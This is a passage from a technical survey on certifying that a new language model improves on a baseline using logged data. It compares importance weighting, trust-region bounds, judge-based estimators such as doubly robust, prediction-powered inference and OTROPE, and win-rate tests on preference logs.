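A second bound, 2T√(κD), uses the KL divergence D of the whole response. It equals 8.2 if D is 0.01 nats. D could be as high as 0.41 nats, so a value of 0.01 assumes that most tokens stay far below their cap. If the total variation distance is also at most 0.005 at each token and 0.05 for the whole response, a third bound gives 4.1.

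This bound of 4.1 is about 400 times smaller than the original limit, but still more than four times the largest possible reward. The assumptions already imply a much tighter bound. If the whole-response distance is at most 0.05, the two models' expected rewards can differ by at most 0.05, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. Anyone who knew this distance could rule out a larger decline without any reward data.

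For the first formula to limit the error to 0.02, κ would have to be about 6 × 10⁻⁸ nats. The candidate could then shift a 50/50 choice by less than 0.02 percentage points, and the KL divergence over the whole response would be at most 0.00024 nats. If the divergence is evenly spread, the whole-response weights of two policies this close are nearly all close to 1, so the error bound becomes useful only where the ordinary test already works well.

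These bounds also require the cap κ to hold after every prefix the models could reach, not just on average. Li and colleagues give an example in which the models agree except after one very rare prefix, where their KL divergence is 1 nat. The average divergence is then close to zero, but the maximum is 1 nat, and a log is unlikely to contain the prefix.

Li and colleagues built a training method, *Trust Region Masking*, on this theory. It computes the exact KL divergence at every token of each response and leaves out the whole response if the divergence at any token exceeds κ. PPO's clipping cannot enforce this limit because it uses only the ratio of the sampled token. Qi and colleagues give two examples of how that ratio can mislead. A token whose probability rises from 0.001% to 0.1% has a ratio of 100, so PPO clips it even though very little probability has moved. But if a token's probability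 falls from 99% to 80%, PPO may leave it alone because the ratio is 0.81, although 19 percentage points have moved.

Masking does not make the improvement guarantee true. If the cap holds everywhere, masking removes no responses. Any response it does remove contains a prefix where the cap fails, so the guarantee no longer applies. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and describe masking as a way to check the assumption and keep damaging responses out of the update. They recommend keeping the acceptance rate above 70%, but any rate below 100% shows that the assumption fails, and a rate of 100% on a finite sample would not prove that it holds.

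They also give a version that does not need the cap to hold everywhere. It lowers the guaranteed gain by the rejection rate, the whole-response total variation distance and an error bound for the accepted responses. With 30% of responses rejected, the predicted gain on the rest would have to exceed 0.30 plus the other two terms to guarantee any improvement.

In the experiments, masking kept training stable for an 8-billion-parameter model, and the model's score on a competition mathematics benchmark rose steadily. One successful setting used a cap of 0.05 nats per token, which is 500 times the cap in the theoretical illustration. With that cap, the bound that gave 35 would be about 2,600 at 4,096 tokens. The theory therefore does not certify the models trained with this rule, although it did suggest a rule that was useful in training.

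In later work from 2026, Qi and colleagues proved a second bound, which limits the error to four times the sum of the token-level total variation distances, averaged over the baseline's responses. A tester can estimate this average from a log without knowing the worst prefix. However, for rewards between 0 and 1, L can never exceed this average. Subtracting four times the average from L therefore leaves a negative number unless the policies are identical, so the bound can show how large a decline might be but can never certify an improvement.

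*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines a cap on each token with a budget for the average distance along every prefix. Its training method can also set stricter limits for early tokens, because an early change affects more of the response. With a uniform cap v and an average budget of u, the limit on the error falls from 2T(T − 1)v² to 2T(T − 1)vu. If the budget is a tenth of the cap, the earlier figure of 1,700 becomes about 170. The limit on the error still grows with T², and the guarantee requires every response the baseline could produce to stay within both the cap and the budget.

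### From an improvement bound to a test on data

Even a tight trust-region bound would be only part of a certified test. It guarantees that the candidate is better than the baseline if the true expectation L exceeds the largest possible error, but a tester has only a finite log and knows neither quantity. The test would have to compute a lower confidence bound on L, subtract the error bound, and accept the candidate only if the result is positive.

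The responses in that log must also be separate from those used for training, for the same reason that the 2015 procedure splits its data. Each trust-region guarantee covers a single update and holds only relative to the policy that generated the latest batch. To certify a finished model against the original baseline, an operator would have to control the errors of every update or apply the bound once to the much larger difference between the two models.

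In the running example, with 100,000 logged responses, the statistical margin for L at δ = 0.05 is at most about 0.016 under the normal approximation. The original error bound is about 5,000, and the best of the tightened bounds is still around 170. Collecting more responses would reduce the statistical margin but not the error bounds, which come from bias. Whole-response weights have no such bias, but they would need about 140 million responses to bring their statistical margin down to 0.02.

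The milder weights thus reduce variance but add bias, and no available bound on that bias is small enough for a test at these response lengths. Developers can accept the bias in training because they do not use the weighted averages to judge the final model. The GSPO, VESPO and Trust Region Masking experiments measured improvement by running the model on benchmark problems and scoring its new responses.

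## Replacing weights with a reward model or judge

A certified test can also use new responses instead of reweighting old ones. An operator who has built a candidate model can run it privately on logged prompts without showing users the output. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) point out in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that off-policy evaluation usually assumes nobody can run the candidate. With language models, generating text is cheap, but collecting *labels*, meaning trusted rewards such as expert ratings, is expensive. A judge can score any number of responses cheaply, but its scores contain errors.

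Let R be a response's label and g the judge's score, both between 0 and 1. The judge's error is R − g, which is negative when the judge overrates the response. Let D be the average judge score over N new responses from the candidate.

| Method | Estimate | Unbiased when |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method | D | the judge's errors average zero on the candidate's responses |
| Doubly robust estimation | D + average of W(R − g) over labelled baseline responses | the weights are exact, or the judge's expected error is zero for every response |
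| Prediction-powered inference | D + average of R − g over labelled responses | the judge's average error is the same on the labelled responses as on the candidate's |

### The direct method

The direct method needs neither weights nor labels. With enough judged responses, D becomes arbitrarily precise, but it converges to the average judge score, which can be far from the expected reward. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, showed that high agreement with experts does little to limit this gap. A judge with 85% agreement, the rate they cite for the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, can still misstate a model's success rate by 15 percentage points, because all its errors may go in one direction. Reliably ranking two models that differ by two points would require more than 99% agreement on both models.

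Some judges grade an answer by comparing it with their own. A model then loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. Among models that correctly answer every question the judge gets right, this completely reverses the ranking, so more accurate models score lower.

Confidence intervals do not help if they treat judge scores as true rewards. Landesberg and Narayan computed 95% intervals this way in 50 repetitions, and none contained the true value. Collecting more scores does not reveal the problem. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that a judge's pairwise verdicts contain no information about how much of a preference reflects quality rather than bias, such as a bias towards longer answers. A test therefore needs labels unless it certifies a learned cost model's score instead of the true cost.

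### Why the doubly robust correction can vanish

Doubly robust estimation corrects D with labelled responses from the log. If the weights are correct, the average of W(R − g) over the baseline's responses equals the average of R − g over the candidate's, for the same reason that the average of WR equals the candidate's expected reward. Adding this correction to D therefore removes the judge's average error. If the weights are wrong but the judge has no expected error on any response, the corrections average zero and add no bias. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) proves that either condition is enough when estimating a language model's expected reward. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) derives a version for preference data, but in practice it clips large weights,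 which makes them inexact.

An operator who recorded the sampling probabilities has exact weights, so the doubly robust estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor. A good judge reduces the variance because the large weights multiply the judge's errors instead of whole rewards. In the running example at 1,000 tokens, plain weighting takes about 140 million labelled responses to certify a gain of 0.02 if most rewards are near 1. The doubly robust estimate takes about 14 million if the judge's squared error averages 0.10 and is unrelated to the weights. The variance still grows exponentially with response length unless something bounds the weights, as in best-of-N sampling.

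In a log of realistic size, the correction may be almost zero. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) proved that it vanishes when nearly all the weights are close to zero. If the weights in a log average at most a, and no error is larger than C, the correction is at most aC. So if D is wrong by b, the doubly robust estimate is still wrong by at least b − aC.

At 5,000 tokens in the running example, 100,000 logged weights typically average about 0.01 or less, although their expected value is 1. Suppose the judge overrates every response by 0.10 and gives the candidate an average score of 0.80, while its true expected reward is 0.70. The correction should be −0.10 but comes out at about −0.001, which leaves an estimate of 0.799. The estimated standard error would also be tiny, because it is computed from the same near-zero weights. A test against a baseline that earns 0.75 would therefore accept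 the candidate even though it is worse. The estimate remains unbiased only because, in rare logs, an enormous weight makes the correction far too large.

Missing weights are a safe error in the plain weighted average because they pull the estimate towards zero, but here they pull it towards the judge's score, so the lower bound can fail. A tester can restore a valid lower bound by weighting 1 + R − g, which is never negative, and subtracting 1 at the end. This bound is as loose as the one from the mirroring trick for costs. At 1,000 tokens, truncation would take 0.39 off the score of even a perfect judge.

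Landesberg and Narayan found no benefit from the weighted correction. They compared five policies on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and treated GPT-5's scores as the true rewards. After they calibrated the judge on a small labelled sample, the direct method ranked pairs of policies correctly 94.4% of the time and doubly robust estimation 94.1%. Self-normalised weighting did so only 38% of the time. They had expected doubly robust estimation to do best and attribute the result to noise from the weighted term.

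### Prediction-powered inference with labels from the candidate

Prediction-powered inference does not use weights. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientific studies with many machine predictions and few trusted measurements. To test a language model this way, the operator draws new responses from the candidate, runs the judge on all of them and asks people to label a random subset. The labelled responses have the same distribution as the rest, so the judge's average error on them is an unbiased estimate of its average error on the candidate. This works with any judge, however inaccurate, if nobody has tuned it on those labels. For yes-or-no judges, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is unbiased at every sample size.

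With n labelled responses and N others that only the judge has scored, the 95% lower bound is

D + ē − 1.645 · √(s_e²/n + s_g²/N),

where ē and s_e² are the mean and variance of the judge's errors, and s_g² is the variance of its scores.

Suppose the candidate succeeds on half the prompts, so its labels have a variance of 0.25. The judge is wrong about 10% of responses, too generous as often as too harsh, so its errors have a variance of 0.10. Without the judge, a margin of 0.02 requires 1.645² × 0.25/0.02², or about 1,700 labels. With the judge and an unlimited number of judged responses, it requires 1.645² × 0.10/0.02², or about 680 labels, 60% fewer. With 100,000 judged responses, it requires about 690. With only 2,000, it requires about 4,400, more than without the judge, because the sampling error in D accounts for most of the margin.

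Angelopoulos and colleagues give examples, ranging from galaxy images to census data, in which the number of labels needed fell by between 15% and 60%.

The saving is smaller with bounds that avoid the normal approximation. If we ignore the sampling error in D, the empirical Bernstein bound needs about 5,400 labels without the judge in this example and 3,400 with it. Hoeffding's inequality needs four times as many labels with the judge as without it, because R − g ranges from −1 to 1, which is twice as wide as the range of R.

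A judge also saves fewer labels when the candidate is very good. Suppose the same judge evaluates a candidate that succeeds 90% of the time, again with equally many errors in each direction. The variance of the labels falls to 0.09, but the variance of the errors is still 0.10, so using the judge would increase the number of labels needed. Multiplying the judge's scores by a suitable factor in both terms prevents this increase and here saves about 20% of the labels.

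Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method can beat this adjusted version when labels and scores are yes-or-no. They also showed that it can save at most half the labels if the judge agrees with the labels at least 50% of the time but no more often than the candidate succeeds. The 60% saving was possible because the judge's 90% agreement rate was higher than the candidate's 50% success rate. In their experiments with yes-or-no scores, the saving exceeded half only when strong models judged a much weaker one. The limit mainly affects new models that are better than the available judges, and matters less for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

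### Why labels from the old model are not enough

Operators often want to reuse labels they already have for the baseline's responses. Without weights, these labels estimate the judge's average error on the baseline. Xiang and colleagues show that applying this estimate to the new model creates a bias equal to the difference between the judge's average errors on the two models, so adding more of these labels does not reduce it.

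This bias can appear even if the judge is equally accurate on both models. Suppose it rejects 10% of good responses and accepts 10% of bad ones from either model. On a baseline that succeeds half the time, the errors cancel and the correction is zero. On a candidate that succeeds 80% of the time, the average judge score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so the estimate is 0.06 too low.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) examines which corrections remain unbiased after such a shift if the judge's error rates for good and bad responses stay the same. In the example, correcting the judge's average score with these two rates gives the correct success rate, (0.74 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.80. But the candidate's bad responses might be more persuasive than the baseline's. If the judge accepts 30% of them instead of 10%, its average score rises to 0.78 and the same formula gives 0.85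 instead of 0.80.

For this reason, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing two models is more fragile than evaluating one. The risk is greatest if developers trained the candidate to score well with the same judge, because this training favours any kind of response the judge overrates.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend an audit, in which people label a few responses from each candidate to check whether the judge's average error is still zero. In their benchmark, a judge calibrated on the original policy remained calibrated for three others but overrated a deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31. An audit easily detects an error this large but can miss a smaller one. With 100 labels and an error variance of 0.10, the average error has a standard error of 0.03, so the audit would usually miss a bias of 0.03. Ruling out a bias of 0.02 takes about as many labels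 as applying prediction-powered inference to the candidate instead.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also correct for labels from a different distribution by multiplying each error by the ratio of the two distributions. For text, this ratio is W, so the method becomes doubly robust estimation again.

### OTROPE

Xiang and colleagues designed OTROPE for cases where all the labels come from the baseline and the weights are unusable or unknown. It uses embeddings of prompts and responses, which lie close together when the texts have similar meanings. The judge's error on a labelled response counts for more if the candidate writes many responses near it.

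The weights come from *optimal transport*, the mathematics of moving mass from one distribution to another with the smallest total penalty. Each of the N candidate responses must receive a mass of 1/N from the labelled responses, and the penalty for moving mass between two responses grows with the distance between their embeddings. A labelled response's weight w is the total mass that leaves it, and the estimate is D + Σ w(R − g).

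Because the weights can take any non-negative values that sum to 1, the plan with the smallest total distance matches each candidate response to its nearest labelled response. The version that Xiang and colleagues ran smooths this rule somewhat. Without smoothing, if three labelled responses have errors of −0.3, 0 and 0.1 and are the nearest neighbours of 60, 30 and 10 candidate responses respectively, the correction is 0.6 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.17, while the unweighted average is −0.07. Since the weights always sum to 1, differences in the texts' probabilities alone cannot make the correction vanish.

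The estimate converges to the true value under two main assumptions:

- **Overlap:** anything the candidate writes must have an embedding close to that of something the baseline could write. This is much easier to satisfy than overlap between exact texts.
- **Smooth errors:** the judge's expected error must depend only on the embedding and change gradually, by at most L times the distance between two responses, for some constant L. This could fail for two medical answers that differ only in the position of a decimal point. Their embeddings may be almost identical, while the judge is right about one and wrong about the other.

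If the judge's own errors shrink to zero everywhere, the estimate converges even with poor weights.

Under a further condition on how densely the baseline's responses fill the space, the part of the error that depends on the number of labels, n, shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/d₀), where d₀ is the effective dimension of the embedded responses. With d₀ = 10, halving OTROPE's bound on this part of the error takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as many labels, whereas halving the error of an ordinary average takes four times as many. The method may do better than its bound in practice. Other parts of the error shrink as the number of unlabelled candidate responses grows.

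Xiang and colleagues tested the method on human preferences, where the expected reward is a model's win rate against a pool of opponents. On Chatbot Arena, the labelled responses came from Koala, a 13-billion-parameter model, and the candidates were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, with true win rates of 0.755 and 0.607. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, the labelled responses came from three open models. One candidate was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the other mixed Claude's responses with human-written ones. The judge was a trained combination of five models, each with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The table gives the mean absolute error of the estimated win rate over ten repetitions, with 1,400 to 1,600 labels.

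| Method | GPT-4 (Arena) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (Arena) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (RewardBench 2) | Claude and human responses (RewardBench 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 0.414 | 0.272 | 0.273 | 0.263 |
| Doubly robust | 0.088 | 0.065 | 0.125 | 0.129 |
| Prediction-powered, baseline labels | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.139 | 0.105 |
| OTROPE | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.103 | 0.071 |

For the first two rows, token probabilities were unavailable, so Xiang and colleagues estimated the importance weights from the output of a classifier trained to distinguish the two policies' responses. These rows therefore do not show how exact weights would perform. OTROPE also had the lowest errors when a majority vote replaced the trained combination of judges. DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model, had errors of 0.15 to 0.23 as the sole judge.

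The results depend on the number of labels and how the text is represented. With 800 labels instead of 1,600, OTROPE's error for GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 0.010 to 0.045. When word counts replaced the embeddings, the error of prediction-powered inference for GPT-4 fell from 0.086 to 0.028, presumably because the trained combination of judges also used the embeddings.

A small average error does not make OTROPE a certified test. A certified test needs a margin that covers the error for one particular candidate with probability 1 − δ, set without knowing the candidate's true value. Xiang and colleagues prove that the estimate converges, but they give no such margin. Multiplying L by the average distance between candidate responses and their labelled neighbours could in principle provide one, but nobody knows L for a real judge. Resampling the log would capture random variation but not the bias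 from neighbours that differ too much from the candidate responses.

The ten repetitions also understate the random variation. On Chatbot Arena, each repetition drew 1,600 of the same 1,615 labelled responses and used the same candidate responses, whose average reward served as the true value. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, this average has a standard error of about 0.015, which is larger than the reported error of 0.010.

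### PERRY's intervals with simulated data

*PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) gives confidence intervals for estimates that combine a log with simulated data. Its method for average performance trains a simulator on half of the log and runs the candidate in it. It then corrects the result using the other half, swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. For each real episode, the correction is WR minus the average simulated return from the same starting point. With a language model, the starting point is the prompt, and judge scores on the candidate's responses could replace the simulated returns.

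The interval has the right coverage in the limit of large samples if the weights are bounded. In this method, W multiplies the whole reward instead of the judge's error, so even a perfect judge removes only the variation between easy and hard prompts. In the running example, the second moment of about 21,000 remains if rewards are near 1.

Mandyam and colleagues sometimes clip weights at √n, which is 316 for 100,000 responses, and their guarantee does not cover the resulting bias. If every response in the running example earned 1, the clipped estimate would average only about 0.70 instead of 1. They found that their intervals contained the true values in tests on inventory management, robotics and medical treatment, but they did not test text generation. A second method gives intervals for a single starting point, but its weights multiply the ratios from a real episode by those from a simulated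 one.

### Logs in which users chose the model

If a service lets users choose between models, its ratings can be misleading even when they are all genuine. Suppose half the users are lenient and rate every response 0.8, while the rest are strict and rate every response 0.6. If 80% of the lenient users and 20% of the strict ones choose the candidate, its logged average is 0.76 and the baseline's is 0.64. With random assignment, both would average 0.70. Importance weights cannot correct this, because the token probabilities contain no information about who gave the rating.

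Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) proved in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* that a small randomised experiment and replayed outputs are together enough to recover each model's expected reward. The experiment assigns models to users at random, which shows how the whole population rates a given response to a prompt. The operator then runs each model on stored prompts and averages the expected ratings of its outputs. This is the direct method with a judge learned from randomised labels. The comparison is valid without the log of users' own choices, but the log can reduce the estimation error.

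The proof requires replayed outputs that match what the model would produce in use and that could also occur in the experiment. Prompts and ratings must mean the same thing in both settings. Users' hidden traits may affect ratings but not the output for a given prompt, so the result applies only to single-round exchanges.

Jin and Syrgkanis compared six estimators on summarisation and coding benchmarks. Most used the log in some way, and none was best throughout. The theorem identifies the right quantity but gives no error bound for a finite experiment, so a certified test would still need a confidence bound. It also covers only models included in the experiment, so an operator must first collect randomised ratings of a new candidate's responses.

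## What logged preference comparisons can certify

A preference log records which of two responses to a prompt a rater preferred. It contains no scores, so a test must either convert the comparisons into scores or certify something that comparisons measure directly, such as the candidate's *win rate*, the probability that a rater prefers its response to the baseline's. Here p(y, y′) denotes the probability that a rater prefers response y to response y′.

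### Turning comparisons into scores

The *Bradley–Terry model*, published in 1952, gives each response a score r and assumes that

p(y, y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(y) − r(y′)])).

A response that scores one point more than its rival wins 73% of the time, and one that scores two points more wins 88%.

The probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding five points to every response to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons, however many there are, fix the scores only up to a constant for each prompt. If the candidate and the baseline answer the same prompts, these constants shift both average scores equally and don't affect the difference. A test can then establish that the candidate is better than the baseline, provided the preference model is right, but not that the candidate's average score reaches some fixed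 level.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), a widely used training method, relies on the same cancellation. It treats β log W as the reward, where β is a positive constant and W is the response's importance weight, and ignores a term that depends only on the prompt. This reward is unsuitable for testing a candidate against its baseline. The candidate's average reward minus the baseline's equals β times the sum of the KL divergences between them in both directions, which is never negative. Every candidate would therefore look at least as good as its baseline, even if training had made it much worse.

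A separate reward model has to generalise, because most logged responses appear in only one comparison. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, note that the Bradley–Terry model came from matching players in games, and question its use where so few responses meet each other. The simplest way to generalise is to assume that the score is a linear function of known features. With one feature φ, the score is θφ, and the candidate's gain is θd, where d is the difference between the two models' average values of φ. An approximate 95% lower bound on the gain, for positive d, is

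θ̂d − 1.645 · d / √(nv),

where θ̂ is the estimate of θ from n comparisons and v is the average of p(1 − p)(φ − φ′)² over the logged pairs.

This bound contains no importance weights, so it doesn't depend on response length. Suppose that citing a source adds 0.5 to a response's score and that the baseline does so half the time. A candidate that cites a source 60% of the time has a gain of 0.05. With 10,000 comparisons the margin is about 0.005, so the test easily certifies the gain. But if the baseline cites a source once in 1,000 responses and the candidate always does, only about 20 of the 10,000 pairs contain one response that cites a source and one that doesn't. The gain is about 0.5, but the margin is 0.76, so the test can't certify the gain and the baseline stays in place.

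Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) found in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that coverage matters in training too. When the true reward is linear, the usual maximum-likelihood estimate converges, but a policy trained on that estimate can fail. A pessimistic estimate gives better policies under certain assumptions about what the data cover. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also start from a maximum-likelihood reward, which they fit to comparisons of whole trajectories.

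The weakness is the assumption about the reward. If raters penalise invented citations and the feature doesn't distinguish them from real ones, the margin doesn't include the resulting error. A neural reward model can capture more, but its error is harder to bound. *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proves that learning a reward from comparisons and then evaluating a policy with it can be almost as efficient as using observed rewards, if the reward is very smooth. But a test needs a number for the margin, and *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that nobody can compute the existing bounds when the complexity of the reward class is unknown. It derives a tighter bound without restricting that complexity.

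### One weight is enough for the win rate

The win rate needs no reward model. Suppose the baseline wrote both responses independently, and let Z be 1 if the rater preferred y and 0 otherwise. To estimate how often the candidate would beat the baseline, a tester has to reweight only y, because y′ already comes from the right opponent:

candidate's win rate = E[W(y) · Z].

The same argument works with the two responses exchanged, so each comparison provides two estimates, W(y)Z and W(y′)(1 − Z). One of them is always zero and the other is the weight of the preferred response. Averaging the two gives

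candidate's win rate = ½ · E[weight of the preferred response].

For example, suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. The baseline writes A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the candidate reverses the proportions, so the weights are 0.25 for A and 4 for B. Raters prefer B to A 70% of the time and choose at random between identical responses. Of the logged pairs, 64% contain A twice, 4% contain B twice and 32% contain one of each. The average weight of the preferred response is

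0.64 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 4 + 0.32 × (0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0.25) = 1.24,

which gives a win rate of 0.62. Working it out directly from the candidate's and baseline's probabilities gives the same figure.

The identity doesn't use the Bradley–Terry model, and the threshold for the candidate's win rate doesn't have to be estimated. Any policy has a win rate of 0.5 against itself if ties count as half a win and raters see the responses in random order. The test therefore accepts the candidate if the lower bound on its win rate exceeds 0.5. The truncated bound is valid here because the weights are never negative.

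The pairs must be a fair sample of the baseline's responses. If the operator in the example discarded pairs of identical responses, the formula would give an impossible win rate of 1.44. Developers also often draw several responses per prompt and have raters compare only the best with the worst, or with another chosen at random. The responses in these pairs don't follow the baseline's distribution, so W is the wrong weight for them.

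Using one weight instead of two avoids making the length problem worse, but the second moment of W still grows exponentially with the number of tokens. In the running example, where the candidate shifts every 50/50 word choice to 55/45, it is about 21,000 at 1,000 tokens. If the labels are nearly unrelated to the weights, the second moment of half the preferred response's weight is about a quarter of this. Reducing the t-test's margin to 0.02 then takes about 35 million logged comparisons, whereas about 1,700 new comparisons between the candidate's and the baseline's responses would be enough.

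With 100,000 logged comparisons, the truncated bound misses substantial improvements when responses are long. Suppose a candidate wins 70% of the time, with about the same win rate for each of its typical responses. Its lower bound would be about 0.69 for 100-token responses but about 0.45 for 1,000-token responses, so the test would keep the baseline in the second case.

A high win rate also doesn't guarantee a high average score. Suppose the baseline's responses all have a Bradley–Terry score of 0, while 80% of the candidate's responses score 1 and 20% score −6. The candidate wins 58.5% of comparisons, but its average score is −0.4. An operator worried about rare, very bad responses would reject this candidate, but a win-rate test with enough data would accept it.

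Weighting alone cannot fix this by estimating the average score instead. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the scores of two responses differ by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the first is preferred. A single label takes only two values, so the average of anything computed from it is a linear function of p and cannot equal this logarithm for every p. A test of the average score therefore has to pool comparisons through a reward model and rely on that model's assumptions.

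### When both responses must come from the candidate

Some questions concern two responses from the same new model. An operator might ask how often raters find one of the candidate's two draft answers clearly better than the other, which indicates how consistent it is. Estimating this from the baseline's pairs requires the product W(y)W(y′). For independent responses to the same prompt, the second moment of the product is

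E[W(y)²W(y′)²] = (E[W²])².

In the running example, this is about 440 million at 1,000 tokens, the same as for a single response of 2,000 tokens. If the second moment varies between prompts, the average of its square is larger than the square of its average, so the product's second moment is even larger.

Comparing two candidates also requires two weights, one for each. So does comparing a candidate with a baseline when a third model wrote the logged responses. An operator who wants to reuse preference data should therefore check which model wrote the responses. A public preference dataset is much less useful for this test than a smaller log from the deployed model.

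### Reusing human rankings

Gao, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback*, argued that existing methods estimate human feedback poorly because it is sparse and can depend on several underlying factors. Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, asked whether feedback on one language model's responses could be used to evaluate another model. In their setting, a model produces an ordered list of K different responses from a set of L possible ones, and a person reorders the list by preference. The model earns a reward of 1 if its first response is the person's favourite. The goal is to estimate how often another model's own lists would put the person's favourite first.

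Researchers have adapted the direct method, importance weighting and doubly robust estimation to this setting, and improved the last two. The reward model is learned from the rankings. Each importance weight is the probability of the whole ordered list under the new model divided by its probability under the old one.

The improvement comes from weighting the set of responses instead of the ordered list. Bhargava and colleagues assume that a person's ranking depends on which responses are in the list but not on their order. The log shows which response the person liked best, so the tester can calculate how likely the new model would have been to put it first. The estimate averages this probability, weighted by the ratio of the set's probabilities under the two models.

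The gain is largest when the list contains every possible response. Suppose each model lists both A and B from the earlier example. The old model puts A first 80% of the time and the new one puts B first 80% of the time, so the ordered lists have weights of 0.25 and 4. The set is always {A, B}, so its weight is 1. Both estimators correctly average 0.62, but weighting the set instead of the ordered list reduces the variance per prompt from 1.87 to 0.076.

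This advantage nearly disappears for long text. When each response has a tiny probability, the probability of a pair is close to twice the product of the two responses' probabilities, so the weight of the set is close to W(y)W(y′). For K responses, the weight is close to a product of K such factors. In the running example, the second moment with seven responses would be about 2 × 10³⁰.

The reward also stops being informative. If a model draws its responses almost independently from an enormous set, its first response is no more likely to be the favourite than any other, so every model scores 1/K. Bhargava and colleagues get an informative score by restricting each model to L responses and rescaling its probabilities to sum to 1. This score measures how well a model's probabilities agree with people's choices among those responses, not whether the model would write better ones.

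Their synthetic tests used seven possible responses per prompt and, by default, 3,000 logged interactions and lists of two. With a correct reward model, the doubly robust method with set weights had the smallest errors, followed by the ordinary doubly robust method. When they made the reward model wrong by adding noise to its features, the direct method became worse than the purely weighted estimators, while the doubly robust methods were less affected. The doubly robust method with set weights was also consistently among the best at ranking policies.

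The language-model test used 500 prompts from Nectar, a dataset with seven responses from popular models for each prompt. Bhargava and colleagues treated Microsoft's Phi-3 as the logging policy and evaluated policies that mixed it with Meta's Llama 3, up to Llama 3 alone. Set weighting had the lowest error for lists of more than two responses, and ordinary list weighting had the highest at every length. The direct method did well for lists of two because most true values were close to 0.5. A constant guess of 0.5 would also have been accurate.

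In this test both models assigned probabilities to seven supplied texts, so the weights never had to cover the full range of what a model could write. Bhargava and colleagues proved that their estimators are unbiased under certain conditions, but they gave no confidence bound on the estimation error, which a certified test would need. Their work is a useful starting point for choosing between a few fixed answers.

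### POSTPI

*High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) moves from estimation to an accept-or-reject guarantee. Its algorithm, POSTPI (Policy Optimization and Safety Test for Policy Improvement), takes a preference dataset, any initial policy and an error rate δ. The probability that POSTPI returns a policy worse than the initial one under the true reward is at most δ, although the algorithm never observes that reward.

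The 2015 test of Thomas and colleagues offered a similar guarantee, but it needed a return for every trajectory, and the user had to specify the required performance level. POSTPI instead uses the initial policy's performance as the required level. This suits preference data, where the difference in reward between two policies may be known even though the absolute level is not. Tse and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback gives no performance guarantee and returns poor policies unacceptably often. They support POSTPI's guarantee with a theoretical analysis and experiments in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated control tasks, where the algorithm reliably met the guarantee.

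The experiments are evidence that preferences can replace observed rewards in a certified test, but they don't show how much data such a test would need for text. A language-model test with the same inputs could estimate the candidate's performance in two ways, and response length affects the two estimates differently.

A test that reweights logged responses must use the full weight W. The tester can still choose any initial policy, but the one-weight identity works only if that policy generated the log. Otherwise, the tester needs one weight for the candidate and another for the initial policy. If both policies were as far from the logging model as the candidate in the running example, the second moment at 1,000 tokens would be about 440 million.

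If the test instead applies a learned reward to new responses from the candidate, it avoids the growing weights, but the learned reward has to be accurate on long responses unlike those the raters compared. A 1,000-token answer can contain one serious mistake of a kind that never appeared in the baseline answers used to train the reward model. The guarantee would cover the true reward only if the confidence bound allowed for the reward model's error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, the same research group's method for language models, keeps preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness separate and tests new responses from the candidate.

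Either way, a guarantee about the true reward needs an assumption that connects that reward to the labels. The candidate that won 58.5% of comparisons but lost 0.4 points on average is better by win rate and worse by average score. The operator cannot determine from the labels alone which standard should matter.

### What "no worse" means when raters disagree

A 60% win rate can arise in two different ways. Every rater might find the responses nearly equal and choose the candidate's 60% of the time. Or 60% of raters might always prefer the candidate's responses, and the other 40% always the baseline's. If each pair gets one label from a randomly chosen rater, the two logs look the same, and the Bradley–Terry model fits a score difference of about 0.41 to both. In the second case, the candidate is worse for 40% of users if they share the raters' preferences. Repeated labels from the same raters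 could distinguish the two cases. A certificate based on single labels covers only the average over the raters, who may not be typical of the users.

*Lecture 8* of the RLHF Book, an online text on reinforcement learning from human feedback, points out that preferences also change during and after labelling and depend on context and framing. For complex responses they can be intransitive, meaning that raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A single score per response cannot represent such a cycle.

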